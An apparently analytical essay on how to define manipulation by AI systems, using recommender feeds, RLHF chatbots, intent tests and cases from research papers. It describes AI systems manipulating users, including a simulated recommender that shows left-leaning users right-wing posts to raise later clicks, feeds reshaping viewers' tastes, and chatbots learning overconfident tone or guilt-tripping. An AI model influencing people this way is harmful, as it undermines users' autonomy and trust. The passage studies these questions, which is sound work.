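# How broadly to define manipulation by AI systems

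## Manipulation, persuasion and systems that learn from people

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that differs from both honest argument and force, but philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition. The disagreement now matters in practice because many AI systems learn from what people click, watch, rate and say. Such a system can come to change its users' beliefs, preferences, moods or behaviour even if nobody designed it to. Influence is the neutral term for any such change, good or bad, and the dispute is over which influence counts as manipulation.

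According to Business Insider, the team behind YouTube's suggestions put views above everything else in early 2011 and told its software to maximise clicks. Views soared, but the software was now favouring videos that attracted clicks over videos that held people's attention. In 2012 YouTube announced a new target, the time a viewer spends watching, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter". Suppose a viewer joins a similar site for its hour-long documentaries. The software, which is trained to encourage longer visits, shows her a few short, loud clips, and when she watches them it shows her more. Two years later she finds documentaries tedious and wants clips. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives a similar example, a recommender whose fast, high-stimulation content may shorten attention spans, and says such changes can be intended or a by-product of optimisation.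 No engineer planned this viewer's change of taste, which raises the question of whether it was manipulation.

The viewer is invented, but feeds do sometimes change people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to an algorithmic feed or a time-ordered one for about seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the time-ordered feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement. It also made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to put Republican priorities such as immigration and crime first, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, though their party allegiance did not shift. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect, perhaps because they kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects,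 but it tested only switching the algorithm off, which did little on X either. So there is good evidence of influence on at least one platform. Whether that influence was manipulation depends on what manipulation is, which no survey of opinions can settle.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and lets her weigh them. A salesman who shows a buyer that a certain car best suits her needs has persuaded her. Coercion uses force or the threat of it, as when a thief says "your money or your life". It is usually out in the open, as the legal scholar Sunstein (2025) points out in *Defining Manipulation*, and the victim may be reasoning soundly, since handing over the wallet is the sensible thing to do. Deception means causing false beliefs on purpose, and it does not require a lie. For example, an airline can advertise a ticket at "just $199"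 without mentioning another $100 in fees.

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term "nudge" for a change in how options are laid out that is meant to help people choose better and leaves every option open. The standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts healthier food at eye level.

For manipulation itself, Sunstein has a family story. His grandmother wanted his mother to make the long trip to Pittsburgh and told her: "You really should visit us. We'll probably die soon." There was no threat in this and no attempt to deceive. His mother felt manipulated all the same. (The grandparents lived for a very long time.)

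*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, while Sunstein prefers to keep the two apart. True statements can also be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells the friend about real, recent crashes.

Nudges are harder still. A surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate will probably get more consent than one who says that 10% of patients die. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to present the odds one way or the other. The philosopher Robert Noggle responds with an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). A man riding a crowded subway to a job interview cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, but he deliberately bumps a rival candidate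 out of the closing doors. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse him. Similarly, a recommender has to put something first in a feed, but that does not excuse a manipulative choice of what to put there.

Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion includes too much. Dressing up for an interview gives the employer almost no rational evidence of what the candidate is like from day to day, and it threatens nobody, yet it seems odd to call it manipulation. Graphic warnings about smoking may add no new information and still be a fair way to convey the danger. Noggle adds that anyone who accepts this definition and also thinks manipulation is always wrong must conclude that rational persuasion is the only legitimate influence. The problem is worse for software. A feed ranks and suggests content and plays the next video, but it almost never argues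 or threatens. Under this definition, nearly everything it does to a person would be manipulation, even cheering her up.

### Three families of account

Noggle sorts most of the better accounts of manipulation into three rough groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, would be the plainest case of bypassing reason, because the message would change what someone does without ever entering her deliberation. But defining manipulation that literally excludes nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation, including guilt trips. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have defended a milder version, which equates manipulation with hidden influence, the kind a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits gaslighting and misdirection well, but not nagging, which is hard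 to overlook. Loosening the definition again, to cover any influence that is not rational, would once more count the candidate in the good suit as a manipulator.

According to trickery accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion out of proportion to its object, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. The model case is Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and irrational feeling. Peer pressure fits these accounts poorly, because friends can pressure a smoker without tricking him.

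On pressure accounts, manipulation can be pressure that is stronger than advice but weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who lets it be known that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced and a little intimidated, but takes it for the sake of the relationship. Most writers who hold pressure accounts claim only that such pressure is enough for manipulation, and do not deny that there are other kinds of manipulation.

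The documentary viewer fits none of the three accounts comfortably. Nobody pressured her, and it is hard to name a false belief she acquired, though a defender of the trickery view might say that the clips drew her attention to the wrong things. The hidden-influence version of bypassing reason comes closest, because she probably never noticed how the ordering of her feed affected her. Some philosophers respond to such mismatches by defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Noggle has proposed that both work by inducing a mistake, and Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster of similar cases with no sharp boundary. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) observe in *Online manipulation* that nearly all these accounts presuppose a manipulator who can form intentions.

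Sunstein's definition is the one most clearly designed for law and policy. He tries eight versions. The first defines manipulation as trickery that fails to respect the victim's "capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Replacing "trickery" with "influence" brings in guilt trips, but also condescension, which is disrespectful without being manipulative. The eighth version covers only influence intended to affect thought or action, and excludes lies and deception. Sunstein calls it a bit too broad and concedes that it does not capture every case, but thinks it may be the best available for regulators. In the earlier *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein 2015), the test was whether a statement or action "sufficiently" engages or appeals to the same capacity. A cheerful jingle clearly does not, so it counts as manipulation under the older test, but it may not be disrespectful. Sunstein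 also does not make wrongness part of the definition, so a doctor can manipulate a patient and be right to do it.

He discusses a case close to that of the video site, in which a social media company's default settings serve up whatever keeps people online, although many of them would choose something else on reflection. He writes that we might well call this a kind of trickery. That judgment depends on what users would choose if they reflected, which may change over time for the documentary viewer. She would choose documentaries at the start, but two years later she may sincerely choose clips, however long she reflects.

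### How the systems learn

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for each user from a very large number, such as the videos in a feed or the products at the top of a search. Its policy is the rule that determines what a user sees next, given what she has seen and chosen so far. The policy is learned rather than written by hand. Engineers write a reward function, which is a scoring rule, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the policy to score higher.

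Real reward functions draw on more than minutes watched. YouTube told Fortune (2019) that in 2016 it had changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured using viewer surveys, likes, dislikes and shares, among other things. But according to *Agentic AI* (2026), platforms in general have converged on behaviour, such as how long people spend on an item or whether they finish it, as their main evidence of what users want.

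The score can also cover a shorter or longer period. Some recommenders count only the next click. The one in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) counts a whole session. Its training objective is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. It learns from records of past sessions produced by an earlier policy.

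The language model behind a chatbot first learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of human writing. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers. A reward function learned from those judgements estimates how much a person would approve of any new answer, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well.

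### Two origins of unplanned manipulation

A system can end up manipulating people because doing so improves its measured performance. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, imagine a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, but also by changing its users, or driving some of them away, until the remaining clicks are easier to predict. Its designers intended only better prediction, but they specified the goal without restricting how the system could reach it.

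*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a person's tastes as a list of numbers u and a video as a list x of the same length. It models the person's engagement as u·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. A recommender can raise engagement by choosing an x that suits u or, given enough steps, by showing videos that change u. Changing u can raise engagement because some tastes are easier to serve, either because more content exists for them or because a strong taste produces more engagement than a lukewarm one. In the paper's simulation, a policy trained for long-term engagement drove users' preferences to a single spot, and a short-sighted policy did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The simulated users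 were built to have changeable tastes, so the experiment is evidence about what training does with such users, but it doesn't measure how changeable real people's tastes are.

Designers sometimes welcome changes in users' tastes. YouTube's Reinforce algorithm was meant to expand viewers' tastes and so lengthen their visits. Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube’s algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, quotes the Google researcher Minmin Chen as saying of it, "We can really lead the users towards a different state". Wider tastes may be a benefit, but the aim of longer visits does not determine which tastes a given viewer will end up with.

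Chatbots trained on human feedback can learn to manipulate in the same way. If raters approve of answers in a confident, authoritative tone even when the answers are wrong, training will favour that tone. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues offers this as a possible explanation of why language models so often sound sure of themselves.

Models can also learn to manipulate people by imitation, without being rewarded for it. Novels and the internet contain many examples of people manipulating one another. A model that learns to continue such text can learn the techniques, and a suitable prompt may bring them out. Filtering the text is difficult because manipulation is often subtle. Finding this source of manipulation requires inspecting the training data as well as the reward function.

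### Missed manipulation and condemned good influence

A definition of manipulation for such systems can be too narrow or too broad. A narrow definition covers fewer cases because it adds conditions such as intent, covertness or harm. With enough of these conditions, it excludes the documentary viewer's case, since nobody meant to change her, every clip was what it appeared to be, and she enjoys herself. If she was manipulated anyway, the definition is wrong to exclude her case.

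A broad definition of manipulation has few conditions, so it would cover a video site that changes what a viewer likes. It would also cover a program that chooses the order of a student's mathematics exercises. Carroll and colleagues use this example to argue against counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Such a tutor has an incentive to change what the student believes, and would be useless otherwise. People may even ask to be influenced. For example, someone may want a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics. Krueger and colleagues likewise do not want to prevent changes of preference that come from good arguments or evidence. Forbidding or disabling influence that people want or benefit from is over-restriction, and a rule built on a broad definition risks a great deal of it. Exempting all influence that people welcome would spare the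 tutor, but it might also exempt the video site, because the viewer, if asked now, will say that she likes the clips.

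## Four conditions that make a definition broad or narrow

Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and identified four conditions that a definition for AI systems can include: the system has an incentive to influence someone, it intends to do so, it does so covertly, and the influence is harmful. A definition can require any combination of these, and if it requires none, all influence counts as manipulation.

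### Incentive

An AI system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward the system gets in training. The video site has an incentive to change its viewer's tastes if people who like clips stay longer. An analyst can check for an incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what and seeing whether any route from the system's choices to its reward runs through the viewer's tastes. Deciding what goes into the diagram is difficult. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system could be acting on some part of a person's mental state that psychology has no concept for yet, which the diagram would then leave out.

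A system's incentives also depend on its power. A system that can do little to people probably has no incentive to change them, because it would gain nothing by trying. It will often have that incentive if it can change them easily, since its reward usually depends on what they do.

On its own, this condition gives a very broad definition. It covers the mathematics tutor, and even a partly trained recommender that has an incentive to change its users but has not yet learned how.

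Requiring an incentive can exclude too much, though, when combined with other conditions. Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, require that the person's response benefit the system in some way, because they want to capture systematic manipulation that the training objective encourages and leave out errors. Carroll and colleagues describe an untrained recommender whose random settings happen to make it covertly and reliably change what people believe about some topic. Without training there is no reward and so no incentive, yet the behaviour looks manipulative. That case is far-fetched, but a language model could realistically learn to guilt-trip people from novels. Training it to continue the novels never involved scoring it on what readers did next, so that training gave it no incentive to manipulate them.

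### Intent

A definition that requires intent excludes cases where a system has an incentive but fails to act on it, through too little data, too little training or chance. It also excludes cases where a system influences someone by accident. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness and does not excuse the system's designers. It concerns only behaviour, so even a lookup table, which lists a response for each situation, could count as planning if its responses matched an optimal planner's.

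One possible test is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it adapts. If clips stopped lengthening visits, and the site then started changing its viewers in some other way, its influence would appear planned.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention more exactly. It describes an agent by its beliefs, which are probabilities over causal models, and by a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. It then defines intended actions and intended outcomes separately.

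An agent intended an action *a* if it had at least one alternative and, by its own beliefs, the expected utility of *a* was at least as high as that of every alternative. Someone having an epileptic seizure has no alternative, so they do not intend their movements. Software can meet this condition easily. By this definition, a well-trained recommender intends nearly everything it shows, because it was trained to pick whatever scores highest.

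The definition of an intended outcome does more work. Louis plants a bomb under the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is to have lunch with Sibella. He would have planted it even if it could not touch Sibella, but not if it could not touch Rufus. He therefore intended to kill Rufus and did not intend to kill Sibella. Formally, take the outcome *O*, hold it at the value that action *a* would give it, and let the agent choose again. The agent intended to affect *O* if some alternative *a′* is now at least as good:

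E[U(*a*)] ≤ max E[U(*a′*, with *O* held as *a* would leave it)]

Sometimes the test has to hold several outcomes fixed at once. If Louis wants both of them dead, either death is reason enough to use the bomb, so he still has a motive when only one death is fixed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, once fixed, would make an alternative at least as good, and they count every outcome in that set as intended.

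The documentary viewer's case shows how the test works, using invented numbers. Suppose the site shows whatever will get her to watch for the most minutes in total. If it shows a documentary tonight, she watches for 60 minutes, her taste stays the same, and she watches for 40 more over the following weeks, for a total of 100. If it shows clips, she watches for only 50 minutes tonight, but her taste changes and she watches for 70 more later, for a total of 120. The site therefore shows clips. Now suppose her taste takes its changed value whatever the site shows. The documentary would then lead to 60 + 70 = 130 minutes, more than the 120 from clips. The site would no longer have a reason to show clips, which means, under the test, that it intended to change her taste.

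Next, suppose a site counts only the minutes she watches tonight, and she would watch clips for 70 minutes or the documentary for 60. The site would show her clips even if her taste stayed the same, so by this test the change in her taste is a side effect, however large it is.

The result can also depend on which alternatives are compared. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have had one that pays the same and pleases his parents. He intended both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job. Likewise, the intentions attributed to a feed may depend on whether it is compared with an empty screen or with a rival's feed.

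Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws on criminal law to define intent. In his account, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees by its own estimate that its action can cause the result, and aims to bring the result about. The result need not be likely. For example, an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends the killing if he hits.

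Under Ashton's definition, an agent aims at a result if it wants that result, or if it had alternatives that it estimated were less likely to bring the result about. Carroll and colleagues summarise this criterion as benefit to the system, which is narrower. On Ashton's wording, a site intended to change the viewer if it showed her clips when its own estimates showed that documentaries would change her less. The same applies to the tutor and to almost any recommender that models its users. Ashton defends this by noting that courts already work this way, because they cannot observe a defendant's aim directly and have to infer it from the choice. But he admits that a car built to minimise every bad outcome might never drive at all.

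Criminal law also has a category for side effects. Suppose a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows that they almost certainly will. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and in English law it can be enough for murder. The passengers are in Sibella's position, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test would miss them. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds a definition to cover them. The addition would still miss the site that counts only tonight's minutes, unless its system predicted the change in the viewer, and a system scored on one evening has little need to learn what people will like next year.

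All these tests depend on knowing what the system values and what it expects its actions to do. Ashton is fairly hopeful about this. He quotes an English judge telling a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off", and replies that one can look inside an algorithm. However, some reinforcement learning is "model-free", meaning that the system learns which actions tend to score well without explicitly predicting their results. Such a system may contain no forecast of the viewer's taste. Companies also rarely let outsiders study their systems, since the findings might embarrass them. Carroll and colleagues suggest examining a model's internal workings or, if it is a language model, simply asking it. Asking seems the weaker method, because a model trained to win approval may give whatever answer people approve of.

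### Recklessness and indifference

Some philosophers think that requiring intent is too strict. Carroll and colleagues cite Marcia Baron, who holds that a manipulator need not be aware of intending to manipulate. It is enough to intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how.

Automated A/B testing shows why this might matter. The software randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a web page, measures which sells more, and installs the winner automatically. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes a designer who wants only a good page and ends up with an exploitative one. A definition that requires an intention to trick would exclude this case, because nobody set out to trick the customers, while Baron's definition would probably cover the designer.

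Recklessness applies less clearly to the software itself. In the American Model Penal Code, being reckless means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a court would have to find that the system registered the risk. Someone also has to say which risks are unjustifiable. Ashton thinks recklessness is in many ways harder for a programmer to prevent than intent, because the programmer must first rank the possible outcomes by how bad they are. Baron may not mean the word in its legal sense, but any version of recklessness needs some standard of due care.

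In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims at some effect through means that were not chosen to reveal reasons to the person. He used to call such influence "careless" but now prefers "indifferent", since a manipulator may plan with great care, as Iago does. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Klenk argues that Iago cares whether his schemes work on Othello, but not whether they show Othello any real reason. Klenk compares this with Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a bullshitter, unlike a liar who wants to pass off something false, doesn't care whether what he says is true.

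The account does not require a manipulator with a mind, because a feature of a system can have a function even if nothing in the system has intentions. If the function of a "watch next video" button is to keep people watching, rather than to give them reasons to watch, the button is manipulative. The site chose the documentary viewer's clips because they lengthen visits, so the account clearly counts her as manipulated, even if nobody and nothing meant to change her.

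The drawback of Klenk's definition is its breadth. It would also cover a music service that plays cheerful songs to keep a subscriber, since the service is not revealing reasons. Klenk concedes that generative AI might turn out to be manipulative by its nature, which would make the label useless for telling good uses from bad. To measure manipulation, he suggests comparing a system's actual output with what it would have produced for the same user if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and treating a gap between the two as a sign of indifference. This seems feasible for a chatbot giving pension advice, but it is much harder to say what a feed of short videos would look like if its purpose were to give reasons.

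### Covertness

For Carroll and colleagues, covertness depends on how aware a person is of the specific ways in which a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The word "specific" matters because a person can notice an attempt to influence her without knowing how it works. *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes how Uber's app would tell drivers who tried to log off that they were, say, $10 short of $330. A driver who reads this message may not realise that the figure is arbitrary and that the message exploits a common weakness for goals.

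Susser and his co-authors argue that this hiddenness makes influence manipulative. Persuasion openly appeals to a person's judgement, while coercion openly removes her acceptable options. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people decide. If the target notices the influence, they count it as only attempted manipulation.

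The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar disagree, and hold that a person can know that someone is manipulating her while it happens. Klenk agrees and gives examples. Guilt trips work on people who recognise them. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and buyers like the house more even though they know why the agent did it. A company makes its subscription so tiresome to cancel that customers give up, though they can see what it is doing.

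Still, requiring manipulation to be covert solves a real problem, which Klenk (2021) states well in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless*, though he rejects the solution. If the influence is in the open and the person goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with it. If she goes along unwillingly, it begins to look like coercion. That seems to leave no separate category for manipulation. An early version of Carroll and colleagues' paper similarly treated a person who knows about the influence and agrees to it as persuaded, and one who does not agree but changes anyway as coerced.

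The cookies are a problem for that division. The agent hasn't persuaded the buyers, because they never agreed to the smell, and hasn't coerced them, because nobody has removed any of their options. Someone who defines manipulation as hidden influence might reply that the buyers know what the smell is for but not how much it has influenced them, so part of the influence is hidden. This reply has some force for the cookies but none for the subscription, where the customer understands every step.

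Klenk also objects that many hidden influences are innocent. A nurse who assists at an operation influences a patient who is not paying attention to her, and people constantly make decisions using mental shortcuts they are unaware of. This objection is weaker against Susser and colleagues, whose definition requires that the influence exploit a weakness as well as be hidden.

A definition that requires concealment has to specify what must be hidden. It could be the aim, the psychological mechanism, or the fact that an AI system produced the message, though the last option might make every unlabelled piece of AI writing count as manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) settles on covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) observes that algorithmic manipulation often conceals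 its aims while the practice is visible. A definition that requires only a hidden aim will therefore cover cases that are missed by one that requires a hidden practice.

Whether a definition requires manipulation to be hidden also affects the remedy. If manipulation is hidden by definition, exposing it ends it, and warnings are the obvious remedy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests one such warning, an interface that shows users which manipulative tactics a chatbot is using. Klenk worries that this thinking moves the burden from the manipulator to the victim, who must learn to spot the tactics. A warning also wouldn't help the customer who already knows why she can't cancel.

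Covertness is hard to measure. Researchers can ask people whether a system influenced them, but people may be wrong about it, and being asked makes them more likely to say yes. Even designers do not fully understand what their systems do. Carroll and colleagues suggest instead testing how well people understand the system, for instance by having them predict its behaviour. People also stop noticing technology they use every day, so the influence of a familiar feed may be covert even though nobody tried to hide it.

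Two works take a position in between. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) counts a targeted influence as manipulative if the influencer intended some aspect of it to stay hidden or disregarded that it would, and as more manipulative the more likely it is to exploit a weakness. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy, since more covert influence is on average more manipulative, though guilt trips show that manipulation can also be open. Using covertness as a proxy seems the most defensible use of the condition, because open manipulation is too ordinary to exclude by definition and concealment is still good evidence that something is wrong.

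### Harm

Carroll and colleagues take their definition of harm from Jonathan Richens and co-authors. By this definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Measuring harm therefore requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and judging which is better for her.

A definition that requires harm excludes the tutor and any nudge that leaves people better off. But it also excludes much political and commercial advertising, which may do no measurable harm at the time and may still threaten people's ability to make up their own minds. One could reply that the loss of autonomy is itself a harm, but then even well-meant manipulation is harmful, and the condition excludes very little.

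A regulator who lists harmful changes, such as becoming more anxious, more gullible or more extreme in politics, still has to judge who is better off, because each entry on the list is a value judgement. Many people in 1890 thought votes for women an extreme idea, and a rule against making readers more extreme would have restricted arguments for it. Some anxiety is also reasonable, and a feed that leaves people more worried about a real flood may have helped them.

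More technical methods depend on the same judgement, but less visibly. One method counts any large change in a person as harm. This assumes that she was fine as she was, but people often change for the better, as when the news corrects a false belief. Another method compares her with how she would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues ask what follows if she would have become more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarised on her own. Whoever builds the measure, even an engineer, must make political decisions about whether that natural course is a good standard and which of her beliefs and moods the system should leave alone.

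For the documentary viewer, Richens's definition gives no answer until somebody decides whether her old tastes or her present ones should do the judging.

### The definition that disappeared

In an early version of their paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed that a system manipulates when it behaves as if it had an incentive to change a person (or some other agent) and were pursuing that incentive covertly and intentionally. Of the four conditions, they left out only harm, and they accepted that some helpful nudges would therefore count as manipulation.

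The words "as if" cover systems like the untrained recommender, which has no incentive but behaves as though it did. But they also let every influence meet the condition, because for any behaviour one can invent a reward function that assigns 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else, and the system then acts as if it pursued that reward. The draft therefore suggested counting only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. For example, a lookup table that covertly influences everyone it interacts with, in many settings, fits a short description such as "keep people watching". If the table influences one person in one setting and acts at random elsewhere, the objective has to be about as complicated as the behaviour itself, and the draft judged that this was probably not manipulation. If a system plans covert influence on people who turn out to be immune to it, the draft called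 this attempted manipulation.

The published version proposes no definition. It sets out the four conditions, ways to measure each, and the difficulties of building each into a definition. Anyone who cites the 2023 paper for the "as if" definition is therefore citing a draft. The draft listed the problem of invented objectives as unsolved, along with the possibility that AI systems represent people in terms humans do not share, so that humans might not recognise a plan to influence someone.

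### Four hard cases

The draft definition is still worth testing. The table applies the four conditions, and Klenk's indifference, to four cases. Three involve human influencers, who have an incentive if they gain what they want when the influence works. In the fourth, a system early in reinforcement learning tries actions at random to find out which ones score well, and one of those actions happens to influence somebody covertly and harmfully. Several entries in the table are open to argument.

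| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covert | Harm | Indifferent to revealing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic smoking warning | Yes | Yes | No, its purpose is plain | No, on most views | Depends on why the agency chose the picture |
| True stories of plane crashes, told to stop a friend flying | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the friend does not know why she is hearing them | Depends on what she misses | Yes, if the speaker chose them only because they work |
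| Opt-out organ donor form | Yes | Yes | Partly: the box is visible, the pull of the default less so | Disputed | Probably, since a default gives no reasons |
| Covert harmful act done once in random exploration | Only if the act happens to raise reward | No | Yes | Yes | No, the act had no aim |

The draft definition counts the crash stories as manipulation, excludes the smoking warning and the random act, and leaves the donor form in doubt. Without the covertness condition, the smoking warning would count as manipulation, which few people would accept. Adding a harm condition would probably exclude the donor form, because the default greatly increases registrations and most people regard that as good. It might also exclude the crash stories if the friend loses only a dull weekend, which seems the wrong reason to decide that the speaker did not manipulate them.

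Klenk's account differs from the others on the smoking warning because its answer depends on how the agency chose the photograph. Officials were revealing a reason if they picked the diseased lung because it conveys the danger better than a percentage does. But if they tried forty photographs and printed the one that cut sales most, they were indifferent to whether it revealed a reason, though the packet might look the same.

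Requiring intent excludes only acts that a system takes at random while exploring. Ashton doubts that the system intends the results of such acts, since the point of exploring is to find out what they are. This seems right for a single act. But if the act raises the reward, reinforcement learning makes it more frequent, and after enough training it becomes part of the system's policy. A definition that requires intent would then cover the act, though it excluded the first occurrence, which affected people in the same way.

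## Arguments for a broad and for a narrow definition

Each condition in a definition of manipulation excludes some legitimate influence, but also some that is manipulative. Klenk compares definitions to searchlights, which bring some things into view and leave others in the dark. A design team that thinks of manipulation as hidden influence will look for different faults, and build a different product, than a team that thinks of it as social pressure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

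The argument for a broad definition goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can yet reliably measure whether an AI system intends to influence someone, or how covertly it does so.
2. AI systems will find ways of manipulating people that nobody has foreseen, and these will escape any list of forbidden tactics.
3. One system can reach millions of people, so a missed case may do grave harm that is hard to reverse.
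4. Therefore all intentional influence, or any significant change in a person's preferences, should count as manipulation.

Only one of the conclusion's two versions is consistent with the claim about measuring intent. If nobody can measure intent, a rule against all intentional influence is also hard to apply. Someone who accepts this difficulty should count every significant change, planned or not, or replace intent with something easier to check, such as an incentive.

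### Who has taken the broad view

Carroll and colleagues name two papers as proposing that all intentional influence is manipulative, harmful or not, but one of them, by Krueger and colleagues, does not propose this. Krueger and colleagues study algorithms that change the data they later receive, including recommenders that change their users, and they stress that such changes can be good. For example, a collision warning system is meant to make its own predictions false by getting drivers to brake.

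Like proponents of a broad definition, Krueger and colleagues worry about unforeseen tactics. Designers cannot give every possible strategy a suitable score in advance, but they can discourage a whole class of strategies "without knowing their exact instantiation" by controlling what a system has an incentive to do.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), the other paper, comes much closer. It gives two definitions for recommenders that use reinforcement learning. "User tampering" is learnable for such a system if the system can affect a user's preferences or opinions and would earn more reward by doing so. The system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make, with the same training, if recommendations had no effect on what people like. Neither definition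 mentions harm or secrecy, and a single changed recommendation is enough to meet the second. A music service would be tampering with its subscribers if it played them a difficult album several times because people who come to love it stay longer.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this on simulated users, each shown 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes these users more likely to click on posts from their own. With left-leaning users, the trained recommender used about the first quarter of the session to identify their side. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked but which made them more likely to click on any left-wing posts it showed them later. It exploited every type of user except the centrist. Few people would defend this recommender, but the same definition would also cover one that made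 its users less partisan in order to get more clicks.

Carroll and colleagues also say that a third paper, *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022), equates manipulation with "any significant change in preference", but the paper's stated definition is narrower. It calls a recommender manipulative when it exploits people's psychological weaknesses and biases, "either intentionally or unintentionally", to do better on measures such as clicks. The paper's measure of manipulation is much broader than this definition. It takes a user's favourites to be the items she is most likely to click when each is shown alone. A recommender's manipulation score rises if, compared with an unbiased ranking, it gets more clicks but a smaller share of them go to those favourites.

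In one of the paper's simulations, the measure works as intended. Travellers choose among three forms of transport: a fast, expensive one, which is their favourite; a slow, cheap one; and a decoy that is slightly slower and more expensive than the cheap one. When the favourite is at the top of the list, it gets about half of the clicks. Moving the cheap option and the decoy to the top raises the overall click rate from 25.6% to 26.4%, and the favourite's share falls to 24%. Part of that fall comes from putting the favourite last, where fewer people look, but the decoy is a well-known trick, and it seems reasonable to call this manipulation.

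In another simulation, items differ in a hidden "quality", and a recommender that plans ahead steers users towards topics of higher average quality, even if they prefer other topics at the start. Compared with a recommender that sticks to their original tastes, it shifts their preferences about eight times as far, and the share of clicks going to their original favourites drops from 67% to 28%. It therefore counts as far more manipulative on both measures, but neither measure distinguishes a shift that benefits users from one that harms them. If quality has its usual meaning, the planner is helping users find better material. In the simulation, however, a high-quality item is just one that uses up less of the user's limited time budget, so that she views more items, and an addictive clip might also fit that definition.

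*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), a study of Amazon's book recommendations, makes the milder claim that changing preferences "could plausibly count as manipulation". In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton and colleagues count bypassing reason, trickery and pressure all as manipulation. Klenk explains this breadth as a safety measure, on the reasoning that a broader definition leads to a safer design, and notes that Kenton and colleagues themselves say the definition may be "too wide-ranging". Carroll and colleagues point out that, under this definition, a story that plays on the reader's emotions might count as manipulation.

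None of these papers supplies the whole four-step argument, which combines worries that different researchers have had. The premises still deserve an answer.

### How well the broad argument holds up

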